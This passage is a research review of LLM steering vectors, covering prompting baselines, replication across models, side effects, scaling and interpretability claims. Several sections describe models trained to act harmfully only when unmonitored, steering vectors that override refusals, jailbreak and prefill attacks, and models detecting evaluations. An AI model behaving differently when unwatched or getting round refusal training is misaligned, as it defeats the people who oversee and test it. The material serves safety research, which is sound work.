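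Learning the strength was also faster than searching for the best fixed strength. On Qwen2.5-7B, learning took just under three minutes per task on one A40 GPU, while the search took an hour because the model had to write full answers at every setting.

### When prompting is the right baseline

Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train chat models to follow instructions. This matters little if the goal is practical control. Someone who wants a more cheerful chatbot can take advantage of that training by writing a prompt, and has no reason to choose a steering vector that works less well.

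A fair comparison also requires similar effort on steering and prompting. If the researcher tries 14 steering strengths on validation questions, they can try several prompts on the same questions and include some of the training examples. In SteerEval, adding three examples to the prompts improved their results at every level of detail. If steering's claimed advantage is that it lasts through long conversations or adds to the effect of a prompt, the experiment should measure that directly.

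For research on a model's internals, the relevant baseline is another steering direction rather than a prompt. A prompt can change behaviour without revealing which activations are responsible, so a better-performing prompt doesn't refute a claim about a particular direction. Hsu and colleagues found that random directions rarely worked with a fixed strength but did surprisingly well with learned strengths, averaging 72% accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 87% for directions found from labelled prompts.

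A paper that claims only to have learned something about a model's internals can reasonably leave out a comparison with prompting. Without that comparison, it has no basis for recommending the steering vector as a way to control the model.

A third argument for steering is that it may work on models that don't follow instructions honestly. The post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* studies vectors that gradient descent finds from one example, by making a chosen answer more or less likely. It accepts that prompting takes few resources and works well in ordinary use, and it discusses a Google DeepMind report in which optimised vectors no longer beat prompting at making Gemini 1.5 more truthful. But it suggests that a model trying to deceive might ignore an instruction to be honest, while steering would act on its activations directly.

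CAA also has a problem here, because it needs examples of the bad behaviour. If a model behaves badly only in rare situations, researchers may not know which inputs to use.

The author tested his approach on one model from Poser, a collection that includes models trained to choose a harmful action only when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them. The Poser paper had tried CAA using only prompts on which the models behaved well, but both adding and subtracting the resulting vector led to harmful choices. The author trained each of his vectors on a single prompt on which the model behaved well. Adding his best vector turned 93.4% of harmless choices into harmful ones, and subtracting it turned 83.4% of harmful choices into harmless ones.

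This is good evidence that steering can produce a behaviour absent from the training example, but weaker evidence that prompting would fail. The Poser results in the post don't include a test of instructing the model to choose the harmless action, and it might have obeyed. In a separate experiment on making Llama-3.1-8B answer harmful requests, a vector succeeded on 93.1% of them. Starting the model's reply with a fixed phrase succeeded on 30.0%, but a single phrase is a weak baseline for text-based methods.

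To use this defence, a paper should show that serious attempts at prompting fail on the same model and test inputs. These attempts should include prompts written by a language model and prompts with examples. The paper should also build its vector only from information someone would have before discovering the bad behaviour.

That restriction also applies to choosing the vector. Results varied considerably with the training example. In a test of 24 vectors on Gemma-2-2B, the best one overcame refusal on 96.9% of harmful requests, but only three exceeded 70%. Someone worried about an unknown trigger can't pick the best vector by testing it on inputs they haven't found. They could instead add each vector on prompts where the model behaves well, select the one that most reliably produces the harmful behaviour, and only then subtract it on the hidden cases. The success rate of a vector selected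 this way would be a better guide to its value as a safeguard than the best result in the set.

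## Tests on other models and of unwanted side effects

People use "failure to replicate" for three different outcomes. Someone may repeat an experiment exactly and get a different result, which suggests that the original result came from an error or a lucky run. A result may hold on the original model but not on another, so the method works on fewer models than the paper suggested. Or an effect may be real but smaller than the paper suggested when someone measures it more strictly.

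Researchers have documented poor transfer and shrinking effects in steering. In their re-tests, Tan, Pres, Braun and their colleagues don't report an exact repeat that contradicted the original result, and the repeated layer sweep on Llama-2-7B-chat agreed with the original.

### DoLa on ten models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tests three methods on far more models than the original papers did. One of them, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It uses the logit lens, which converts the activation at any layer into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. DoLa finds the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the last layer's, then favours the tokens whose probability grew most from that layer to the last.

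Suppose the last layer gives "Sydney" a 45% probability as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 40%, while the earlier layer gave them 30% and 5%. Sydney's probability has grown by a factor of 1.5 and Canberra's by a factor of 8, so DoLa chooses Canberra. DoLa relies on the assumption that factual knowledge enters the computation gradually and mostly in later layers.

Chuang and colleagues, who introduced DoLa, tested it only on the first generation of Llama models. When Da Silva and colleagues ran it on the 7B version, they reproduced the published accuracy at picking the single best answer on TruthfulQA, which was 0.32 with DoLa and 0.26 without it. A second TruthfulQA score, the share of probability that goes to correct answers, came out much lower than published because the original evaluation had added up the logarithms of DoLa's ratios as if they were log-probabilities. Log-probabilities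 are never positive, but the logarithms of these ratios can be, so an answer could gain or lose points just for being long. With this error corrected, DoLa raised the score from 0.41 to 0.52 instead of 0.64, about half the original improvement.

On most other models there was no improvement left to halve:

| Model | TruthfulQA, unsteered | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, unsteered | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
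| Llama 1 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 | 58% | 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 76% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 76% | 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 69% | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 | 0.54 | 83% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 | 82% | 82% |

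With DoLa, only Llama 1 improved clearly on both TruthfulQA and FACTOR, a test in which the model picks the correct continuation of a news text. Pythia improved on TruthfulQA but got worse on FACTOR, and both Qwen models got worse on TruthfulQA. OLMo started out about as weak as Llama 1 but gained nothing, so initial weakness alone doesn't explain which models DoLa helps.

Da Silva and colleagues suggest a reason. When they applied the logit lens to TruthfulQA questions, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers both stayed low through the early layers and then rose sharply at the same layer. Comparing the last layer with an earlier one therefore does little to identify the correct answer.

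### Function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models

The other two methods try to replace the examples in a prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a language model will usually continue with "slow" because it picks up the task from the examples, which is called in-context learning. Both methods compress the examples into one vector that should make the model do the task on a prompt without examples.

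To make a task vector, the experimenter runs a prompt with five examples and saves the activation at one layer. The experimenter then runs a new prompt and replaces the activation at that layer with the saved one. To make a function vector, the experimenter gives the model examples with shuffled answers and finds the attention heads whose normal outputs best restore the right answer. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs, and the experimenter adds it to the residual stream.

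Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tested task vectors on somewhat fewer because of software problems. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation to and from four languages. They divided accuracy with the vector by accuracy with five examples, so if accuracy is 60% with the vector and 80% with the examples, the vector has recovered 75% of the accuracy.

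| Share of model-task combinations that recovered at least | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even the better figures are optimistic, because the table uses the best score the search found on the same 50 word pairs. The search tried eight head counts and eight strengths at every layer, or 2,048 settings for a model with 32 layers. However, 90% recovery is a demanding standard for one vector, and about three quarters of the combinations reached 50%.

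The difference between the first two rows matters most to anyone with a small budget. At the 90% level, searching for better settings raised the success rate from 20% to 52%, so many apparent failures came from using settings that suited the original models but not the new ones. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, for example, the function vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, whereas the original paper found that ten were generally enough in GPT-J.

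Nobody can yet predict which models these methods will fail on. Da Silva and colleagues compared numbers of layers, attention types, vocabulary sizes and other design choices, and found no pattern. They also suspected the second round of training that many recent models get, but OLMo, the one model they could check, behaved the same before and after it. They call all three methods extremely brittle and their assumptions flawed. That seems fair for DoLa but is too strong as a general verdict on the two kinds of vector, since task vectors worked decently in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more.

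Their paper also complains that much interpretability research appears in blog posts, with exciting results and little formal evaluation. But testing on too few models is evidently not limited to informal research, since DoLa appeared at ICLR and task vectors at EMNLP, both large peer-reviewed conferences.

None of the three methods is CAA. DoLa doesn't add a vector, and task vectors replace an activation instead of shifting it. Function vectors are the closest, but they come from selected attention heads rather than from a difference between two sets of texts, and they are meant to produce exact words, which difference-in-means does badly. The study therefore gives a reason to test CAA on several models, but it doesn't show that CAA fails on them. There is less direct evidence on CAA, and it comes mainly from the comparison of Llama and Qwen by Tan and colleagues.

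### A result that depended on the examples

In-context vectors are more similar to CAA, because they come from differences between paired texts. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) tested them against function vectors on Llama-2-7B-chat. Function vectors did better on word tasks such as antonyms and capital cities, while in-context vectors were better at changing the tone of a text. On a task that asks for a positive continuation of a negative review, function vectors reduced the share of positive continuations from 24% to 15%.

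Brumley and colleagues also ran something close to an exact repeat of an earlier experiment, and it failed. The original paper on in-context vectors had reported that they could make a model capitalise words. When Brumley and colleagues followed the original recipe, accuracy was 26%, against 29% with no steering. They then rewrote the training pairs as questions and answers, with a random string as the wrong answer and the capitalised word as the right one, and accuracy rose to 67%. Their prompts and data differed from the original ones, so the first attempt doesn't refute the original claim. But the two results show that the format of the examples, which a paper might mention only in an appendix, can decide whether steering works.

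On the review task, the new format produced 87% positive continuations, but the text was badly repetitive. The 87% covers only answers that passed a check for repetition, and for some vectors, up to 40% of the answers could have failed that check without the vector being excluded. Brumley did the work in SPAR, a mentored research programme, so this careful negative result also came from low-cost research.

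### What steering does to ordinary answers

A vector can produce the intended behaviour and still make the model worse at other tasks. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues measured this in *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024), using Llama-2-7B-chat and a vector for refusing harmful requests. They built the vector by difference-in-means and added it at layers 2 to 22. They measured ordinary helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, with answers marked out of 10 by GPT-4.

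They also ran jailbreak attacks, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and lets the model continue.

| Llama-2-7B-chat with | Jailbreaks that succeed | Prefill attacks that succeed | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Steering, strength 0.25 | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
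| Steering, strength 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Steering, strength 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| First cautious system prompt | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |
| Second cautious system prompt | 15.2% | 88% | 4.44 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |

The strongest steering stopped nine more of the 50 prefill attacks and lowered the MT-Bench score by almost two points. Stickland and colleagues say in a footnote that the loss from steering is in some cases roughly equal to halving the compute used to train the model, and give a drop of one MT-Bench point as an example. This conveys the scale, but it is a rough equivalence and not a measurement. It also doesn't mean that the model has lost knowledge, because its normal performance returns when the vector is switched off.

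Prompting did worse than steering on helpfulness here. Both system prompts made the model refuse too many harmless requests, although they stopped more jailbreaks. Only two prompts were tested, and better ones might have avoided the problem. Fine-tuning, which used the same harmful requests and some ordinary conversations, was the best choice overall. It lowered helpfulness by a tenth of a point and stopped more jailbreaks than the strongest steering, but slightly fewer prefill attacks.

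One way to reduce the damage is to train the model so that its answers to ordinary requests stay close to the original ones even while the vector is active. Stickland and colleagues did this, and steering the trained model at strength 0.5 gave an MT-Bench score of 6.43 instead of 6.05. Another is to steer only when a classifier flags the request. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model, classified every MT-Bench question as safe and flagged 70% of the requests in the jailbreak test, so ordinary answers would stay the same. Both options raise the cost of the experiment, since the first requires fine-tuning and the second requires another model of about the same size.

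Damage to fluency also makes it hard to compare vectors on behaviour alone. Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, therefore proposed a score that combines the changes in behaviour and perplexity. They used it on Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the base versions of both. Truthfulness was easy to steer, but humour took a lot of tuning.

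Steering for appropriateness, defined as helping with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, didn't work at all. The vector changed how often the model complied with requests in general. Perplexity can't detect this side effect, because a refusal of a harmless request can still be fluent. The failure is surprising because a simple classifier could use Llama's activations to tell appropriate answers from inappropriate ones with about 90% accuracy.

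### Eleven side effects at once

*Does Steering Break Your Model?*, from October 2026, introduces SteerScope, a test suite that measures eleven side effects. They cover relevance, fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, formatting instructions, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, jailbreaks, and refusal of harmless requests. The suite compares 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 AxBench-style concepts. For each method and strength, it expresses each of the eleven losses as a fraction of that measure's full range, then averages them.

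Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects on average. One was the trained method of Heyman and Vandeputte, which had narrowly beaten prompting on AxBench. In SteerScope it again expressed the concept more strongly, but with an average loss of 12% of the range on the larger model. Its lead over prompting is therefore another result that looks weaker under a stricter measure, although someone who needs the strongest possible effect may still accept the side effects.

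An average of eleven measures depends on the weight given to each, so *Does Steering Break Your Model?* repeats the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When all possible sets were equally likely, more than 99.8% of draws had no method that beat prompting on both counts. When a few measures dominated the average, that share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. The conclusion is safe unless a user cares about only one or two side effects.

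The suite also tests the methods on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are results for Gemma-2-2B, all on scales of 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
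| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Steering with the difference-in-means vector induced the concept just as strongly in the other languages, but the damage to relevance and fluency more than doubled. A researcher who measured only the target behaviour would have concluded that the vector transfers perfectly.

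Poor training data is a less likely explanation for these results than for the AxBench ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote both answers in every pair in response to the same instruction, so the vector shouldn't contain a difference between two models' writing styles. Difference-in-means was still weak, possibly because SteerScope steers only at layer 20. In AxBench, the method had already done worse at that layer than at layer 10 of the smaller model. SteerScope doesn't test CAA with its multiple-choice pairs, and most of the suite's concepts are topics rather than traits such as sycophancy.

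The scores for concept, relevance and fluency also depend on an LLM judge. AxBench reports a correlation of 0.58 between this judge and human raters, about the same as between two human raters (0.57). The judge can replace a human rater, but human raters agree only moderately about these answers.

Some weak interventions had a helpful side effect, slightly improving Gemma-2-2B's score on general knowledge. The improvement disappeared or became a loss when the experimenters reversed the vector. The direction wouldn't matter if any small disturbance helped, so the concept itself must interact with the questions. A random vector is therefore a useful control for side effects as well as for the target behaviour.

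### From 7 billion parameters to frontier models

Most steering experiments use models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. An experiment on a 7B model can show that a method works on at least one model and can cheaply expose a mistake in the method, but it can't reliably predict the effect on a much larger model. The effect can differ even between models of equal size from the same company, as DoLa's results on Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B show.

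The evidence on model size is mixed. DoLa helped none of the three models with 70 billion parameters or more, while task vectors were more reliable in larger models. Hsu and colleagues found that steering with a fixed strength performed about equally well on the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. Jeong reports that Anthropic's emotion vectors strongly changed Claude's behaviour, which is evidence that steering can work in a model at or near the frontier.

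The 2026 post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that steering will stop working as models improve. If the vector is too weak, the model recovers and gives its usual answer, and if it is too strong, the text becomes incoherent, so steering works only at strengths in between. The author expects this range to shrink as models get better at detecting and correcting odd text of their own, until no usable strength is left. The post reports that Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, already shows some recovery, and that models can sometimes detect that someone is steering them.

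The author is mainly worried about safety testing. Some models recognise when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in the test less informative. Researchers can use steering to suppress this recognition, but they would lose that tool if steering stopped working.

To test the idea, the author had Claude run an experiment on Gemma 3 models of several sizes. The models were asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon), and the steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in an otherwise identical sentence. Five small Python problems tested general ability. At some steering strengths, the smaller models said "owl" and still solved the problems. The larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two more questions, tested only on the three smallest models, the range of strengths that produced a wrong answer without harming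 general ability also narrowed as model size increased.

This is a small experiment with the simplest kind of steering. Each vector comes from one pair of words, and with only five coding problems, the coding score can only fall in steps of 20 percentage points. The vector in the main test subtracts "hawk", although the correct answer is "falcon". Making a model state a false fact may also be unusually hard. The author agrees that this probably explains much of the difficulty, but is more worried by the difference between the model sizes.

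That difference could arise without detection or resistance. In the comments, the author suggests that larger models store facts in more layers and with more redundancy, so one vector can't override them. If so, we could infer little from the result about traits such as refusal or cheerfulness, where there is no stored fact to override, or about how soon frontier models will resist steering. The post bases its timing on an analogy with test recognition, which grew from the first signs in Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to a serious obstacle for evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, but the growth of one ability is weak evidence about the growth of another.

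One commenter had tested a different method, which learns its interventions by gradient descent. They tried it on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear limit as size increased. Another objected that better steering methods may keep pace with larger models. The author replied that safety work would then depend on someone continually finding better methods, and that this would be worse than having a method that stays reliable.

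A more informative test would apply the same recipe for an ordinary trait to every size of one model family, and record at each size the range of multipliers that changes the trait without harming fluency or other abilities. It should also check whether long answers drift back to the unsteered behaviour, because that would distinguish recovery from a vector that never had much effect. A small project could do much of this.

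## What a working steering vector shows about how a model represents a concept

Researchers also use steering to learn how a model works. Typically, a researcher builds a vector from honest and dishonest text, finds that adding it makes answers more honest, and concludes that the vector is the model's representation of honesty. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that process images. Adding a "blue" vector and subtracting a "red" one made a Qwen model treat a red rose as blue. The paper presents such successes on varied photographs as a sign that its vectors capture "a robust representation of color".

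Calling a steering vector "the model's representation of honesty" makes three claims beyond the fact that it works. "The" implies that no other vector would work equally well. "Representation" implies that the model uses this direction even without steering. "Honesty" implies that the vector carries that concept rather than something that often accompanies it, such as a formal tone.

### Why different vectors can act alike

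Suppose an activation has three numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃. The later layers compute the logit difference for the honest answer as m = h₁ + h₂, and use h₃ for something else. Adding the vector v = (2, 0, 0) to the activation raises m by 2.

Now take u = (1, −1, 0). Adding u raises h₁ and lowers h₂ by the same amount, so m stays the same, and so does h₃. The later layers ignore u, and adding any multiple of it to v leaves the effect unchanged:

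| Vector | Change in m | Cosine similarity with v |
|---|---|---|
| v = (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| v + u = (3, −1, 0) | 2 | 0.95 |
| v − 2u = (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| v − 3u = (−1, 3, 0) | 2 | −0.32 |

Someone who sees only the model's output can't tell which of the four vectors was added, even though one is perpendicular to v and another points partly backwards. Each vector is (1, 1, 0) plus some multiple of u, and (1, 1, 0) is the shortest vector with this effect. The model has a definite way of computing m, and a researcher could recover it by removing the directions that the later layers ignore, if they knew which those were.

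### The non-identifiability result

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a general result. A quantity is non-identifiable if even unlimited data of a given kind can't determine it. They approximate the effect of steering on the logits o as

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where α is the steering strength and J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each logit responds to a small change in each number of the activation. If Ju = 0, then J(v + u) = Jv, so v and v + u have the same effect.

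The proof assumes that the model is smooth enough for this approximation, that the prompts vary enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and that at least some changes to the activation affect the logits. It also needs a direction u that has no effect. If such a direction exists, infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions act like v.

There may be no direction u that has no effect on the output. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation and about 50,000 logits, one per possible token, a change in any direction could change the logits. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that most of these changes are tiny, but this makes the vectors only nearly equivalent. Their definition of equivalence also requires the same output on every prompt, so u would have to have no effect on any prompt, even though J changes from one prompt to the next.

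The proof doesn't cover strong steering either, because the linear approximation holds only for small changes. Suppose the later layers in the example also add 5 × max(0, h₁ − 4) to m, and the unsteered activation is (1, 1, 0). Adding either (2, 0, 0) or (0, 2, 0) once gives m = 4. Adding the first vector twice gives m = 11, while adding the second twice gives m = 6, so an experimenter who tried several multipliers could tell the vectors apart.

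The definition of equivalence also compares only outputs, although anyone who builds a steering vector has access to the activations. If the activations for honest and dishonest texts differ along v but not along u, that is a reason to prefer v.

### What the experiments add

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including formality and politeness, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector v and used classifiers to score the text. The scores differed from those for v alone by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and they treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. But each added vector had a length of 1, whatever the length of v, so it may have been too short to affect the text.

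An appendix reports a test of vectors perpendicular to v and equal to it in length. Adding one shifted the logits 85% to 105% as much as steering with v did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama, so the later layers do not ignore these vectors.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise instead that these shifts are smaller than those from replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But the replacement would cause a larger shift even in a model that ignored no direction, because it removes v's effect as well as adding the random vector's. If the two effects are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives the expected total. For formality in Llama, this is √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135, and the measured value was 137.

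Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate that the later layers ignore 94% of Llama's activation space. They used only 200 prompts, and 200 activations can't vary in more than 200 directions, so at least 95% of the 4,096 dimensions would look empty in any model. The paper also reports 57 active directions, which would leave 98.6% of the space, not 94%. Later layers may still use directions along which activations rarely vary, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify that those directions are ignored.

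The classifier scores support the claim that the vector changes how formal the text is. But text can change in many ways without becoming more or less formal, so many vectors may produce equally formal text while differing in their other effects. A test of formality alone can't show which of them, if any, is the model's own representation of formality.

### More than 800 vectors that write code

In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, an informal experiment from the MATS fellowship, Jacob G-W (2024) started with a vector at layer 8 of Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat that made the model answer in Python. G-W then used gradient descent to find a second vector, perpendicular to the first, that produced similar activations at layer 16, and repeated the search, requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code,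 though G-W judged this mostly from its answers to one prompt.

The original vector had a length of 7 and the later ones about 20. When the author shortened some of the later vectors to 7, they stopped working. We would expect this from the example above if a long vector consists mostly of directions that the later layers ignore.

When steered with the average of the first 20 coding vectors, the model refused the request, as it normally would. A commenter pointed out that averaging n perpendicular vectors of length a gives a vector of length a/√n. For 20 vectors of length 20, that is about 4.5, and even the individual vectors had failed at a greater length than that. When the author multiplied the averages by √n to restore the length, the model wrote code again.

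Other commenters suggested that all the vectors contain a small part of one true coding direction, d. This is possible, but the part must be very small. The squared cosines between d and any set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so if 800 vectors share d equally, each has a cosine with d of at most 1/√800, or 0.035. A random vector with 2,048 numbers typically has a cosine with d of about ±1/√2048, or ±0.022. An easy test would be to steer the model with random vectors of length 30 or so. If this explanation is right, some of them should make it write code too, unless their length disrupts it first.

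Another commenter noted that the layers in between are nonlinear and can turn very different inputs into similar outputs. This commenter checked and found that the coding vectors led to similar activations at layer 16, while random vectors didn't. But the search had selected the coding vectors for that similarity, so the check doesn't explain why so many coding vectors exist.

The author also considered that the model may store common concepts such as code redundantly, or that the vectors may be unnatural inputs that happen to work. The vectors for code and jailbreaking had many close equivalents, while those for talking like an alien species and posing science problems had fewer. This pattern fits the redundancy explanation, but the author noticed it only afterwards.

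Making the model write code evidently isn't enough to single out one direction. But an ordinary steering vector, made by averaging real activations, isn't an arbitrary choice from the 800 vectors, because gradient descent can find vectors that averaging would never produce.

### Effects through unused pathways

A vector can also work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this for activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of a model into another. Its example is a network with three internal units:

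- Unit 1 copies the input, but nothing reads it.
- Unit 2 affects the output but is always 0 in normal use.
- Unit 3 carries the input to the output.

Suppose an experimenter runs the network on the number 3 and copies in activations from a run on 7, but only along the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally. Unit 1 is 4 higher in the run on 7 and unit 2 is the same in both, so the patch adds 2 to each. If the output includes twice the value of unit 2, it rises from 3 to 7, the same result as replacing unit 3. The experimenter might conclude that units 1 and 2 carry the input to the output, although neither does in normal use.

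Something similar can happen in language models. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching one such direction reduced a logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole component at the same place increased it by 8%. Patching the whole component doesn't activate a dormant unit, because the unit is dormant in both runs. But this comparison doesn't reliably identify a false result, since a direction that the original authors considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole component. Other researchers have replied that effects through dormant pathways can still be meaningful.

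For patching, one check is to discard the part of the direction that later layers do not read. In the example, this leaves only unit 2, which has the same value in both runs, so the effect disappears. The check works less well for steering, because steering adds a fixed amount to unit 2 regardless of the other units. A more useful check is to measure how much ordinary activations vary along the part that later layers read. If they hardly vary there, the vector probably works through a pathway that the model rarely uses.

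### Why intervention is still better evidence than correlation

A steering result is nevertheless stronger evidence than a correlation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain why using three levels of causal claim from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

| Level | Question about refusal |
|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict whether the model refuses? |
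| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? |
| Counterfactual | On one particular request that the model answered, what change would have made it refuse? |

A linear probe can show only that a model's activations are associated with a concept. A probe for refusal, for example, may pick up something that accompanies refusal without causing it, such as the topic of the request. In AxBench, linear probes detected concepts well but steered badly. A steering experiment keeps the prompt and parameters the same and changes only the vector, so the vector must have caused any difference beyond random variation.

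Joshi and colleagues conclude that a working vector is a means of controlling the model. A researcher needs further evidence to claim that the model itself uses the vector as a variable, such as evidence that the vector works on other kinds of input, affects little else, and combines predictably with the model's other computations. Adding a vector also tests only whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, so the researcher has to remove that direction to find out whether the model needs it.

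A steering vector that fails is much weaker evidence than one that works, because the concept may still be present in the activations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in a nonlinear form that difference-in-means misses.

### An audit of overclaiming

Joshi and colleagues also estimated how often interpretability papers claim more than their methods can support. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and assigned a level to each claim's method and a level to its wording. They counted "predicts" as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. A claim had a gap if its wording was at a higher level than its method. For example, "the model represents honesty" has a gap of one level if the evidence comes from steering.

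Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, found a gap in 53.5% of the claims. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims from fixed instructions. Their rates ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large, and Claude's rate fell to 41.9%. Agreement on the size of the gap was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All seven models agreed on whether there was a gap for only 48% of the claims.

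The rate depends heavily on what a few verbs mean. The raters' instructions treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the paper's checklist for authors classes "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. An author who uses a probe and writes "encodes" therefore hasn't overclaimed under the checklist. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gaps came only from conventional phrasing, the rate fell from 53.5% to 47.0%. They warn against using the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

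The sample covers interpretability broadly, and Joshi and colleagues don't give a separate rate for steering, so we can't tell from it whether steering papers overclaim more than others. The ratings by the seven models, and a partial set by an eighth, cost about $139, so repeating them on steering papers alone would be affordable.

### Controls that narrow the claim

The most common control is a random vector of the same length, which tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found an average gain of 0.124 for CAA across 109 settings and almost none for random vectors. Average gains were also near zero for vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and for random vectors scaled to disrupt unrelated prompts as much as CAA did. The paper concludes that the effect is specific to the learned direction, but not that this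 direction is the model's only representation of the behaviour.

An average effect near zero can hide large effects in both directions, so one random vector isn't enough as a control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random vector shifted the target measure by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the six steering strengths.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy using 320 vectors of each of three kinds, all scaled to cause about the same disruption on neutral prompts. The CAA vectors had an average effect of 4.23 on the logit difference.

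| Comparison vectors | 95th percentile of effect | Vectors that beat CAA | Cosine with CAA of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random, within the main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Same pairs, with the two texts swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

A random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to the CAA vector, so it is fairly easy to beat. Vectors computed after randomly swapping the texts in some pairs provide a harder test, which CAA narrowly failed at the 1% level chosen in advance. But all four vectors that beat CAA were similar to it, with cosines above 0.8. The pairs differ largely along one line, so their average difference often stays close to that line even after random swaps. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who use this control also report how similar the comparison vectors are to the original.

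Comparing a steering vector with vectors for related concepts tests whether its effect is specific to the intended concept. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared function vectors for a target task with other vectors of the same length. In Llama, the target vector had an effect of 0.82, and no comparison vector exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the target vector had an effect of 0.54, well above a random vector's 0.18, but three structured comparison vectors had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. A researcher who used only the random control would have wrongly concluded that the Qwen vector was specific to its task. For an honesty vector, suitable comparisons might be vectors for politeness, confidence and formality, which each take only a few more minutes to build.

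Testing on a new task or answer format can reveal whether a vector follows the concept or some detail of the training examples. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. With these letters, steering raised the target answer's score relative to the opposing answer's by 4.63. They then reused the same vectors with A meaning expected, B taboo and C normal. The letter that had originally marked the target still gained 3.00, while the answer with the target meaning lost 0.33. The vectors were therefore mainly steering towards a letter, a problem that randomising the letters in the training data is meant to prevent. On another dataset of moral judgements, the effect mostly followed the meaning, so the same method can produce either kind of vector.

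## What the field gained and lost from low-cost steering projects

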